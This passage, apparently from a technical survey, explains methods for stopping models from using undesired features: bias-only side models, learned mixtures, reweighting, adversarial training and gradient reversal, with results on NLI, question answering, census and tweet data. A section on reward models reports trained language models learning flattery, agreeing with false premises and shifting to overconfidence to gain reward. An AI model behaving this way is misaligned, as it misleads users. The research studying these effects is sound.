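The independence assumption often fails, including for negation words. For example, a hypothesis might contradict the premise "The shop opens at nine". If the hypothesis still says that the shop opens at nine after any negation word is blanked out, it must have contained one to contradict the premise. If it says noon, it needn't have contained one. The rest of the pair therefore carries information about the negation word even when the label is known. The assumption is likely to fail in this way for any feature that is necessary in the sense of Joshi and colleagues, meaning that changing it can change the correct label.

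When the assumption fails, dividing P(Y | S, Z) by P(Y | Z) no longer removes Z, so the main model has to use the feature for the product to be correct.

### Overcompensation and the learned mixture

To see how much this matters, Clark and colleagues added two versions of their artificial-token experiment. In the original, the first token of the hypothesis matched the label 80% of the time. In the first new version, it matched the label only 3% of the time, so it usually ruled out one of the three classes. The second broke the assumption by adding a token at the end of the hypothesis that showed whether the first token was reliable. In 80% of pairs, the end token was "0" and the first token matched the label with 90% probability. In the other 20%, the end token was "1" and the first token was random.

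The bias-only model saw only the start token, which matched the label in about 79% of all pairs. It was therefore about 79% confident in the indicated class even when the end token was "1" and 33% would have been right. The main model could correct the product only by lowering its own probability for that class. Without other evidence, it would have to give that class about 6% to bring the product to 33%. The sentences provide other evidence, so the distortion was smaller. When the end token was "1", the main model gave the indicated class 22.5% on average, where an unbiased model would give 33%. This is called *overcompensation*, and it leaves the main model biased against the answer that the feature indicates once the side model is removed.

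The *learned mixture* is Clark and colleagues' remedy. It raises the side model's probabilities to a power g that the main model computes separately for each input:

p̂_j ∝ p_j · b_j^g(x).

At g = 1 this is the plain product, and at g = 0 the side model has no effect. The formula for g rules out negative values, which would reverse the side model's prediction. In the version with the end token, g averaged 1.91 when the start token was reliable and 0.00 when it was random. The main model then gave the indicated class 34.5%, close to the correct 33%.

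With the learned mixture, training can set g to 0 for every input and let the main model learn the undesired feature itself, as in ordinary training. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues tried adding a term to the loss that penalises entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. The entropy is that of the side model's probabilities after g is applied and the results are rescaled. For side-model probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it is 1.10 at g = 0, 0.39 at g = 1 and 0.04 at g = 2, so the term adds most to the loss when the side model is switched off. On one question-answering dataset, the average g was 0.13 without the term and 5.16 with it.

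They compared these methods with a simpler baseline, *reweighting*, which uses the side model but no product. It multiplies each example's loss by one minus the probability that the side model gives to the right class. In the three-class example above, examples on which the feature works get a weight of 0.1 and the exceptions get 0.95. The feature then indicates the right class in about 49% of the weighted data, down from 90% but still well above the 33% expected by chance, so this formula weakens the incentive to use the feature without removing it.

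The table shows accuracy on shifted test sets, in which the start token was random. The last row is for a network trained with random tokens from the beginning.

| Training method | Token matches the label 80% of the time | Token rules out one class | Reliability of the token varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Product | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
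| Learned mixture | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Learned mixture with entropy term | 76.8% | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| Random tokens in training | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

Reweighting did poorly when the token ruled out a class. The bias-only model gave the right answer a probability of about 50% on almost every pair, so almost every pair received the same weight. The plain product worked well in both versions that satisfy the independence assumption, but scored about four points lower than the learned mixture in the version that violates it.

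### Results on harder test sets

Artificial tokens are easy to isolate, so Clark and colleagues also used datasets with more natural shifts between training and testing.

- VQA-CP contains questions about pictures. In training, "tennis" is the most common answer to questions that begin with "What sport", while in the test it is "skiing". The bias-only model received only the type of question.
- Adversarial SQuAD asks questions about a passage to which someone has added a misleading sentence that resembles the question. The bias-only model scored sentences by the words they shared with the question.
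- TriviaQA-CP, which Clark and colleagues built, leaves all questions about one kind of thing out of the training set and tests on those questions. The bias-only model received only labels for the names in the passage, such as "person" or "location".
- For HANS, the word-overlap test set, the bias-only model was a linear classifier with five measures of overlap and word similarity.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product | Learned mixture | With entropy term |
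|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP | 39.2 | 40.1 | 39.9 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 42.5 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 42.3 | 51.8 |
| TriviaQA-CP, locations held out | 41.2 | 40.1 | 44.4 | 41.2 | 47.8 |
| HANS, with BERT | 62.4 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 64.0 | 66.2 |

The scores are percentages that measure accuracy on VQA-CP and HANS, word overlap with the correct answer on SQuAD, and exact matches on TriviaQA.

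The paper's headline gains, rounded down, are 12 points in visual question answering and 9 and 6 points on two tests of question answering about text. They all come from the variant with the entropy term, whose strength Clark and colleagues tuned on the test sets. The plain product, which needed no tuning, gained 0.8, 4.6 and 3.2 points on the same three tests.

The learned mixture did much better than the product on VQA-CP, even without the entropy term, plausibly because the type of question predicts the answer better for some pictures than for others. The usual answer to "How many" questions in training was 2. The mixture set g to 5.61 for a picture of two animals and to 0.17 for a picture of 17 birds. Across the test data, g correlated strongly with the bias-only model's expected accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.77).

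Reweighting, the simplest method, had the highest average on HANS, but each average is over eight runs that varied a great deal. Ordinary BERT ranged from 58.0% to 66.0%, reweighting from 62.5% to 74.5%, and the product from 60.6% to 71.5%. With this much variation, the 1.3-point gap between reweighting and the product is weak evidence that reweighting is better. Both averages are far enough above ordinary BERT's for the improvement to be credible.

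### Variants, and how strong to make the side model

Clark and colleagues cite concurrent work by He, Zha and Wang that also uses the product, *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019). The main model fits the residual, which is whatever the bias-only model leaves unexplained.

In *Towards Debiasing DNN Models from Spurious Feature Influence* (2022), Du, Tang and colleagues used a bias-only model without combining its predictions with the main model's in a product. They trained the bias-only model to rely as heavily as possible on sensitive attributes of people. They then trained the main model with an extra loss that pushed the explanations of its predictions to be orthogonal to those of the bias-only model's predictions. This targets how the main model reaches an answer as well as the answer, though it depends on the explanations being accurate.

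All of these methods need a side model that learns the undesired feature and little else. This is easy when the side model's input is a single token. When the feature is spread over a sentence, developers have to choose how powerful the side model should be. In *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried side models ranging from simple classifiers to a full-sized BERT. They always used BERT as the main model and the product as the training method.

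The best size for the side model depended on the feature. One test used MultiNLI pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the label is not entailment. The main model got 28.6% of these right without a side model, 38.9% with logistic regression as the side model, 45.3% with a tiny BERT and 37.8% with a full-sized one. In a fact-checking dataset where the wording of a claim often reveals the verdict, the full-sized BERT worked best, raising accuracy on claims with misleading wording from 82.5% to 89.8%.

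A side model that is too strong may also learn core features, and the product then discourages the main model from using them. The same experiments showed that an overconfident side model can lower accuracy on ordinary test data. Combining side models for several features can also lower accuracy. Including one for negation words sometimes did so on HANS, where the hypotheses contain no negation words.

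### Reward models that favour long answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model is itself trained and has undesired features. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked the better one. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that answer A beats answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the reward model's score for an answer.

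People often prefer the longer answer, sometimes because it contains more useful detail. A reward model can learn to reward length itself, and a language model trained on its scores then becomes wordy. A reward model can learn to reward flattery in the same way. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), if people prefer answers that accept a question's premise, a reward model can learn to reward agreement, and training a language model on that reward can increase its agreement with false premises. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists wordiness, flattery and tone among the shortcuts that reward models learn.

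The product carries over to pairs of answers. If a bias-only model gives the answers scores b_A and b_B, multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling gives

σ((r_A − r_B) + (b_A − b_B)).

Suppose the main reward model scores both answers equally and the bias-only model gives the longer answer a 90% chance of being preferred. The gradient on the main model's score difference then has size 0.1 if people preferred the longer answer and 0.9 if they preferred the shorter one. In ordinary training, it would have size 0.5 in either case.

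In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used a product of this kind against length bias. They trained both models together instead of freezing the bias-only model, an arrangement they took from Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020). The main reward model had 7 billion parameters and the bias-only model 560 million. The bias-only model read the whole answer, but they added random noise to the numbers representing each word to obscure some of the meaning. They later trained the policy using rewards from the main model alone.

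In one experiment, reinforcement learning lengthened answers by an average of 34% with an ordinary reward model and 14% with the product-trained reward model. Human judges comparing the two policies gave the product version 57.5% of the points, with ties counted as half.

The side model probably learned something about quality as well as length. In ablation tests, bias-only models picked the preferred answer about 67% of the time, nearly as often as the main reward models. Always picking the longer answer would be right only 58% of the time on a test set drawn from the same source. The method as printed is also hard to interpret, because its formula takes the logarithm of each model's score, and scores can be negative.

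Later comparisons of this product with other methods show mixed results. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained two language models with several reward models and averaged accuracy over nine benchmarks. With one language model, the product-trained reward model led to 63.1%, slightly below the 63.3% from an ordinary reward model. With the other, it led to 57.9%, compared with 56.9% from the ordinary one. Li and colleagues' own method did better on both (66.2% and 59.3%), but it reads the feature from the reward model's internal activations. They also tested their method on flattery, by inserting "Yes, you are right." into some answers, but left the product out of that test because it was designed to address length.

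Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, adapted the idea to reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. Their side model, which they call a bias estimator, also reads a noisy version of the input. During training they multiply the main model's score r by σ(b), where b is the side model's output. They also penalise correlation between r and the length of the step and reward correlation between b and that length. Unlike Clark and colleagues, they keep the side model after training. The final score is

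r · σ(b) − c · σ(b) − α · length,

where c and α are constants. The first two terms equal (r − c) · σ(b). A larger b therefore lowers the final score only when r is below c, so the side model's correction works as intended for some steps and not for others, unless c is large.

Zheng and colleagues used these scores to choose the best of 16 solutions to each problem. With solutions written by a 70-billion-parameter language model, average accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems was 57.9% with the ordinary reward model, 59.2% with Shen and colleagues' product and 61.5% with CoLD. The average length of the chosen solutions fell from 440 with the ordinary reward model to 369 with the product and 258 with CoLD. But with solutions from two smaller language models, the product was less accurate than the ordinary reward model (46.3% against 48.2%, and 43.9% against 44.8%), while CoLD was slightly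 more accurate.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also reweights training pairs, but it tests the reward model directly instead of using a bias-only model. It edits answers in ways that keep their meaning, measures how much the reward model's preference shifts, and gives pairs with large shifts less weight. It repeats this test as the reward model trains.

### A study of length bias in full

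*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a side model whose only input is length, so the side model cannot learn anything else. It predicts the reward model's score instead of the human label. The method uses a penalty to push the reward model's scores away from this prediction, rather than multiplying the two models' outputs.

Training has three stages. Zhao and colleagues first train an ordinary reward model on 30,000 pairs of answers and let it pick up the length bias. They then train a small network to predict the reward model's score r from the number of tokens in the answer. Its loss is −|ρ(r, r̂)|, where r̂ is the prediction and ρ is the correlation coefficient over a batch of answers, so training makes the prediction follow the score as closely as length allows. In the last stage they train the reward model further on the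 loss

L_preference + |ρ(r, r̂)|,

where L_preference is the Bradley–Terry loss. This is the general objective with a penalty weight of 1. The two models take turns, eight steps at a time, so the side model can adjust when the reward model's use of length changes.

Earlier penalties were designed for scores that rise with length in a straight line, so they may miss a curved relationship. For example, if answers of 50, 100 and 150 tokens score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation between score and length is zero, although length completely determines the score. A side model that can fit a curve reproduces these scores exactly, so the penalty is at its maximum. The real curve was less extreme, with scores rising steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattening and in some cases falling slightly.

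Zhao and colleagues tested the method on reward models built from two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. They measured how often each reward model agreed with human preferences, then used the reward models in two ways. In *best of 8*, a language model writes eight answers and the reward model picks one. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a language model trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Here, the reward model labelled the better answer in each of 8,000 pairs. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with those of the starting model, and the win rates below are corrected for GPT-4's bias towards long answers.

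| Measure | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, penalised | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.8% | 66.4% | 67.3% |
| Pairs where people preferred the longer answer | 80.7% | 73.6% | 80.9% | 69.1% |
| Pairs where people preferred the shorter answer | 56.9% | 65.7% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Best of 8: win rate | 68.3% | 72.6% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Best of 8: average tokens | 148 | 125 | 179 | 123 |
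| DPO: win rate | 58.6% | 62.2% | 57.4% | 59.5% |
| DPO: average tokens | 254 | 174 | 267 | 189 |

The second and third rows give the most direct evidence that reliance on length fell. A reward model that judged by length alone would score 100% in one row and 0% in the other. The gap between the two rows shrank from 24 to 8 points for Qwen and from 33 to 3 points for Gemma, while overall agreement hardly changed. Answers became shorter and won more often. The models trained with DPO also did slightly better on two other benchmarks, one for conversation and one for following instructions.

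Zhao and colleagues also tested a fixed penalty per token and ODIN, a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality, but not Shen and colleagues' product. In best of 8, ODIN came within 1.2 points of their method's win rate with Qwen and within 3.2 points with Gemma. The tables give no margins of error, so the smaller difference may be noise. The study left out full reinforcement learning, which was too resource-intensive and too sensitive to its settings. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers much more extensively than picking the best of eight does.

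Hardt and colleagues' objection to demographic parity also applies to this penalty. If long answers are sometimes better because they explain more, a perfect reward model would score them higher on average and be penalised for it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that good answers may tend to be longer, and that users sometimes ask for detail.

Removing one undesired feature can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning and subtracted a fixed penalty for every token from the reward. Answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither change occurred without the length penalty, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause them. They attribute this to training shifting to confidence as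 another way to get reward. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift. Their experiment used no side model, but a side model whose only input is length would not detect a shift to confidence or flattery either.

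## Side models that try to read the feature from the main model

Developers train an adversary to predict the undesired feature from the main model's output or internal activations, and train the main model to make those predictions fail. A bias-only model, by contrast, works from part of the input. Developers need training examples labelled with the feature, but they don't have to know how the main model encodes it.

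### The update rule

In the method of Zhang and colleagues, both models take a step at the same time. The adversary takes an ordinary step that lowers its own loss, L_A. The main model's parameters W move in the direction opposite to

∇_W L_P − proj_{∇_W L_A} ∇_W L_P − α ∇_W L_A.

Here L_P is the loss on the main task, ∇_W L is the gradient of a loss L with respect to W, proj_h g is the part of g that points along h, and α is the penalty weight. The first term is the ordinary training gradient. The middle term removes the part of that gradient that would affect the adversary's loss, so that progress on the task doesn't make the feature easier to predict. The last term makes the step raise the adversary's loss.

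Suppose the main model has two parameters, the task gradient is (2, 1) and the adversary's gradient is (1, 0). An ordinary step in the direction (−2, −1) lowers both losses, so the main model improves partly by revealing the feature. The part of the task gradient along the adversary's gradient is (2, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1). With α = 0.25, the whole expression is (−0.25, 1) and the step is (0.25, −1). For small steps, the task loss then falls at a rate of 0.5 and the adversary's loss rises at a rate of 0.25. Without the middle term, the step would be (−1.75, −1) and would lower the adversary's loss despite the penalty. Without the last term, the step would leave the adversary's loss unchanged, and Zhang and colleagues expect that random noise in training would then help the adversary.

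### Gradient reversal

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) uses an older and simpler rule. It places a *gradient reversal layer* between the main model's internal activations and the adversary. The layer passes the activations forward unchanged but multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ on the way back. A single round of backpropagation therefore improves the adversary and also changes the main model's earlier layers so that the adversary does worse.

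In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) developed the method to transfer a classifier from one kind of data to another. They had labelled examples from one source, such as reviews of one type of product, and unlabelled examples from another. The undesired feature was which source an example came from. In a toy problem, the labelled data were two interlocking half-moons of points, and the unlabelled data were the same shapes rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified some of the rotated points, while the network with gradient reversal classified all of them correctly.

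Ganin and colleagues attach the adversary to a hidden layer, so the layers after it receive only the task gradient. Zhang and colleagues attach it to the final output, so its gradient reaches every parameter. Ganin and colleagues' rule, gradient reversal, also has no projection. In the two-parameter example it gives (2 − λ, 1), so the step helps the adversary when λ is below 2. The rule with the projection is equivalent to gradient reversal with a penalty weight that is recalculated at every step and equals 2 + α in this example.

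### What the guarantee requires

Zhang and colleagues give a proof that adversarial training can make the output independent of the feature. It uses entropy, which here equals the lowest average loss that any predictor of the feature can reach. Without any information this is H(Z), and with the main model's output it is H(Z|Ŷ). The argument has three steps:

1. The adversary is optimal, so its loss equals H(Z|Ŷ).
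2. The adversary does no better than it would without the output, so its loss equals H(Z).
3. H(Z|Ŷ) therefore equals H(Z), which is only possible if Ŷ and Z are independent.

If the adversary also receives the true label Y, the same argument applies to H(Z|Ŷ, Y) and H(Z|Y), and leads to equality of odds. The table gives the lowest loss an adversary can reach in the negation example when it reads the classifier's yes-or-no answer.

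| Classifier | Adversary reads the answer | Adversary reads the answer and the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the negation rule | 0 | 0 |
| Judges by meaning, 85% right | 0.527 | 0.325 |
| Always right | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Gives every pair the same answer | 0.693 | 0.325 |

An adversary that is given only the answer penalises the classifier that is always right more than the one that makes mistakes. If the adversary is also given the true label, only the negation rule's answers help it predict the feature.

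The logic is sound, but each premise is hard to satisfy. A real adversary can miss information, so a loss of 0.693 doesn't prove that the output contains no information about the feature. Suppose a classifier's logit is 2 or −2 with equal probability when a negation word is present, and 0 when none is. An adversary that computes a weighted sum of its inputs learns nothing from this logit, while one that measures its distance from zero is always right. Zhang and colleagues note that a linear adversary can only rule out a linear relationship. Ganin and colleagues' guarantee requires an adversary that can represent every function the label predictor can.

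The premise that the adversary does no better than chance is about its loss, but researchers often report its accuracy. If the feature is present in 30% of the examples that get one answer and 10% of those that get the other, the adversary's best guess is "absent" in both cases, so seeing the main model's output doesn't improve its accuracy, even though the output carries information about the feature. Accuracy far below chance isn't a success either, because reversing the adversary's predictions would bring it far above chance.

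Zhang and colleagues also prove that if training converges, it ends at a point where the adversary gains nothing from the main model's output. The proof assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's parameters and concave in the main model's, which roughly means that neither model can get stuck in a local optimum. They acknowledge in a footnote that most uses of neural networks don't meet these assumptions.

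Even if all the premises hold, the proof establishes independence, and a model can use a feature and still be independent of it, as the toy example with u and r showed. The independence also applies only to data like the training data. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows that plain independence between a model's internal representation and a group can fail when the share of positive labels in a group changes. Independence given the label still holds after such a change, as long as the inputs within each class and group stay the same.

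They also point out that plain independence limits accuracy. If a classifier gives positive answers at the same rate in two groups, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' shares of positive labels. In the negation example, those shares are 90% and 10%, so the error rates must add up to at least 80 percentage points. Because the two groups are equally large, no such classifier can get more than 60% of the training pairs right.

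### Equal error rates on census data

In their main practical test, Zhang and colleagues used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The undesired feature was the person's sex, and the goal was equality of odds. Both the main model and the side model were close to logistic regression.

| Error rate on the test set | Women, ordinary | Men, ordinary | Women, penalised | Men, penalised |
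|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 2.48% | 9.17% | 6.47% | 7.01% |
| False negatives | 44.92% | 36.67% | 44.58% | 43.49% |

The gap in false positive rates fell from 6.7 percentage points to 0.5, and the gap in false negative rates from 8.3 to 1.1. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The paper describes the remaining gaps as equality of odds to within 1%, though the false negative gap is slightly larger than that. Neither was statistically significant, but the test set contained only 590 high-earning women, so the sampling error on the false negative gap is about four points in either direction. That is too large to confirm that the true gap is as small as one point.

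The gap closed mostly because the penalised model missed 222 more high-earning men than the ordinary model did. It missed only two fewer high-earning women. Equality of odds doesn't distinguish between improving predictions for one group and worsening them for the other.

This result took some tuning. The first models got stuck in local minima and often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equality of odds. Zhang and colleagues then let α grow with the square root of the number of training steps and shrank the main model's step size faster than α grew. They call the method "touchy" because wrong settings quickly make training diverge.

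Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation*, the documentation for an open-source version of the method, gives similar warnings. In its first example, which uses the same census data and aims for demographic parity, the penalised model put 98% of women and 48% of men in the same income class. After changes that included a growing α and a falling learning rate, the shares were 74% and 87%, which reduced the gap from 50 points to 13. The method is still used on other kinds of data. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) used an adversary to reduce the gender information in three image classifiers, which lowered the accuracy of each by between 0.7% and 1.3%.

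### What a newly trained classifier can recover

A simple way to check the adversary is to freeze the main model after training and train a new classifier to predict the feature from its activations. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) did this with networks that read tweets. One network predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative, and the undesired feature was the author's race, inferred from dialect and location. Elazar and Goldberg used gradient reversal and balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

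During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, the level expected if training had fully succeeded, and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data it was 49.0%, but a new classifier with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same data, reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, a new classifier reached 59.7%. Results were similar on the other tasks, which involved predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user.

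| Main task and undesired feature | Feature recovered after ordinary training | Feature recovered after adversarial training | Change in main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | −2.7 points |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | +0.3 points |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | −1.9 points |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | −2.2 points |

The adversary removed some of the information, especially about race. Elazar and Goldberg found that a new classifier could recover the feature even from the network's training examples. The remaining leak was therefore not due to overfitting, in which the network would have removed the feature only from the examples it trained on. Rare words may explain part of the leak. The tweets that new classifiers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words, and training may have updated the network's representations of those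 words too few times to remove their link to a group.

A stronger adversary helped only up to a point. Larger adversaries worked better for gender and age but not for race in the sentiment task. With λ = 5, the sentiment classifier learned nothing. Five adversaries at once reduced the recovery of race to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn the main task. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also found that, in models that predict age, gradient reversal made attributes harder to recover but a new classifier could still recover them.

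Parikh and colleagues likewise found that most well-known removal methods fail to remove demographic information accurately. They suggest that the benefits in earlier studies may depend on this failure. To test this, they used a different kind of network that removed most of the information. On census data, removing it regardless of the label increased the violation of equality of odds from 0.28 to 0.40, while removing it separately within each label reduced the violation to 0.08.

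Recovering a feature doesn't show that the main model uses it. In *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes* (Fuchs, Groth and colleagues, 2019), a network predicted from pictures whether block towers would fall. In the training pictures, a tower fell exactly when some block would have been unstable without the blocks above it. In harder test pictures, this clue was always wrong. Training the network against an adversary that tried to predict the clue from the network's last hidden layer raised the network's accuracy on the hard pictures from 66% to 88%. Fuchs and colleagues then froze the network and kept training the adversary, whose accuracy at predicting the clue rose to the level it would have had without adversarial training.

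The network therefore relied less on the clue but still held the information. Fuchs and colleagues think the network kept changing how it represented the clue, so that neither the adversary nor the network's own final layer could keep up. This would explain how an adversary can stay at chance level without being optimal. The adversary was also trained with labels for both the hard and the easy pictures, which developers may not have.

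When the penalty weight was too large, at around 10, accuracy on the main task fell and the network's predictions became more correlated with the clue again. Fuchs and colleagues trained the network to make the adversary predict the wrong answer, which is numerically easier than maximising the adversary's loss. But the network has to represent the clue to push the adversary's accuracy below 50%.

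### When the objective favours using the feature

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that weak adversaries are not the only problem. They prove that the combined objective can give a better score to a main model that uses the undesired feature than to one that doesn't. The proof is about a classifier's *margin*, which is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example. A larger margin means that even the hardest examples are clearly on the right side.

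They illustrate the argument with a classifier that predicts a person's profession and should not use gender. In the following invented data, the sign of the profession feature gives the correct profession, and the sign of the gender feature gives the gender. The last column is the sum of the two features, divided by √2 to make its margin comparable with that of the profession feature alone.

| Profession feature | Gender feature | Score from profession alone | Score from both |
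|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| −3 | 1 | −3 | −1.41 |

Both scores have the right sign for everyone, so both classify profession perfectly. The margin is 1 for the score from profession alone and 1.41 for the score from both, because gender happens to push the score in the correct direction for the two people closest to the boundary. A logistic-regression adversary predicts gender with 50% accuracy from either score. Its loss is 0.59 with the score from profession alone and 0.693, which is chance level, with the score from both. The score that uses gender therefore does better on the main task and gives the adversary a higher loss, so it is better under the objective at every penalty weight.

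A stronger adversary would not change this, because each value in the last column belongs to one person of each gender. The score therefore contains no information about gender, even for an adversary that knows the true profession. Yet changing only the third person's gender would raise their score from 1.41 to 2.83.

The theorem assumes that the earlier layers are frozen, that profession and gender occupy separate parts of the representation, and that training maximises the margin. Kumar and colleagues dropped these assumptions in their experiments. In one, on MultiNLI, the label was contradiction and the undesired feature was the presence of negation words. On sentence pairs that break the link between negation and contradiction, they measured how far a classifier's accuracy fell below that of a *clean* classifier, which they trained on examples with a single value of the feature. Adversarial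 training reduced this shortfall but left a substantial part of it. It made no significant difference on two datasets of tweets, and it introduced a shortfall on an artificial dataset where ordinary training had produced none.

They also started adversarial training from a clean MultiNLI classifier, which a good method should have left unchanged. After several rounds, the classifier began to rely on negation. These experiments followed Elazar and Goldberg's setup, in which the adversary doesn't receive the true label, so they are weaker evidence against the version that Zhang and colleagues used for equality of odds.

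Without the label, the adversary's accuracy is also hard to interpret. If negation and contradiction go together in 90% of the pairs, even a perfect classifier's answers predict negation with 90% accuracy. Adversarial training in the MultiNLI experiment lowered the adversary's accuracy only to about this level. Kumar and colleagues note that reaching this level doesn't prove the feature is gone.

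A classifier trained to predict the undesired feature may also use core features. Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the part of the representation that encodes the undesired feature is enough to predict it perfectly. Removing whatever the classifier uses then damages the main task. They showed this for the projection technique from *Amnesic Probing*, which reduced clean MultiNLI classifiers to random guessing whenever the feature and the label were correlated. A fall in accuracy after such a projection is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the main model used the undesired feature.

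### Several different adversaries

One response to these results is to make the adversaries more varied. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) trains several adversaries on the same hidden layer. Adversaries that differ only in their random starting values tend to learn the same thing. The paper therefore adds a loss that pushes their internal representations to be orthogonal, so that each adversary learns to detect a different trace of the feature.

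They predicted the sentiment of tweets, with dialect as the undesired feature. In the training data, 80% of the tweets in one dialect were happy and 80% of those in the other were sad, while the test data were balanced. The table gives averages over ten runs. The gap is the difference between the two dialects' true positive rates, and the last two columns show how often a linear classifier could recover the dialect.

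| Training method | Accuracy | Gap | Recovered from activations | Recovered from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6% | 31.8 points | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| Projection | 68.5% | 25.1 points | 66.6% | 66.2% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 points | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Several adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 points | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Several adversaries, made orthogonal | 74.5% | 8.4 points | 84.5% | 61.1% |

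The orthogonal adversaries gave the smallest gap, and their results varied less between runs. The dialect was still almost as easy to recover from the activations as after ordinary training. Projection removed far more of that information but reduced the gap much less than any of the adversaries did. Han and colleagues attribute part of the leak to the frozen network that supplied the text representations.

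### Penalties on mutual information

Another approach is to penalise the *mutual information* between the output and the feature, I(Ŷ; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|Ŷ), which is the amount by which the output reduces uncertainty about the feature. In the negation example, this is 0.693 for the negation rule and 0.166 for the classifier that judges by meaning.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) uses such a penalty to decide which neurons to remove from a trained image classifier, without changing the remaining weights. A side classifier reads the activations just before the final layer and predicts the undesired feature Z. The method minimises the task loss plus γ · I(Ẑ; Z), where γ is the penalty weight and I(Ẑ; Z) is the mutual information between the prediction Ẑ and Z. It keeps training the side classifier as it removes neurons.

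The penalty is supposed to work because I(Ẑ; Z) is an upper bound on I(Ŷ; Z), so lowering one should limit the other. The proof requires the side classifier to be perfect, and the supplement to *Bias In, Bias Out?* acknowledges that this "cannot be always ensured". Even when the side classifier is perfect, I(Ẑ; Z) equals H(Z), the largest value that mutual information with the feature can have, so the bound does not constrain the main model. Once the penalty starts to work, the side classifier makes mistakes and the proof no longer applies.

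The bound would also hold under the weaker condition that the side classifier extracts all the information about the feature that the activations contain. The final layer computes its output from the activations, so the output can't contain more of this information than they do. But this condition again assumes an optimal adversary, so it has the same difficulties.

The method often worked well. One experiment used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where the colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images but only at chance level in the test images. Removing neurons raised test accuracy from 88.9% to 96.1%. When the colour matched in 99.7% of the training images, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 90.8%. At 99.9%, the original network did no better than guessing, and removing neurons only raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 15.7%, probably because it had never learned the shapes.

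The method also gives extra weight to images whose colour doesn't match the digit, so these gains don't measure the effect of the penalty alone. At 99%, each of these images counts 891 times as much as a matching one, which strongly encourages the main model to learn shapes even without a side classifier.

### A production classifier at Google

*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of applying adversarial training to a classifier at Google that predicted whether content broke a product's policy. The company acted against content that scored above a threshold. The classifier's mistakes affected some groups of users more than others. Few users had shared their demographic details, so the developers could use these details for training and testing but not as inputs to the finished classifier.

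They divided the false positive rate for a group by the rate for everyone else, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. They compared content with similar ratings from human reviewers, because some groups had more borderline cases. For the first group, the original linear model had a ratio of 2.62. Replacing it with a small neural network, trained without any penalty, lowered the ratio to 1.44. They then added an adversary that read the last hidden layer and predicted group membership, using only content that did not break the policy. The ratio fell to 1.04, and the group's false positive rate also fell.

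Despite this result, Beutel and colleagues looked for an alternative, because adversarial training was sometimes unstable and hard to do reliably. They replaced the adversary with the penalty

λ · |Corr(ŷ, s)|,

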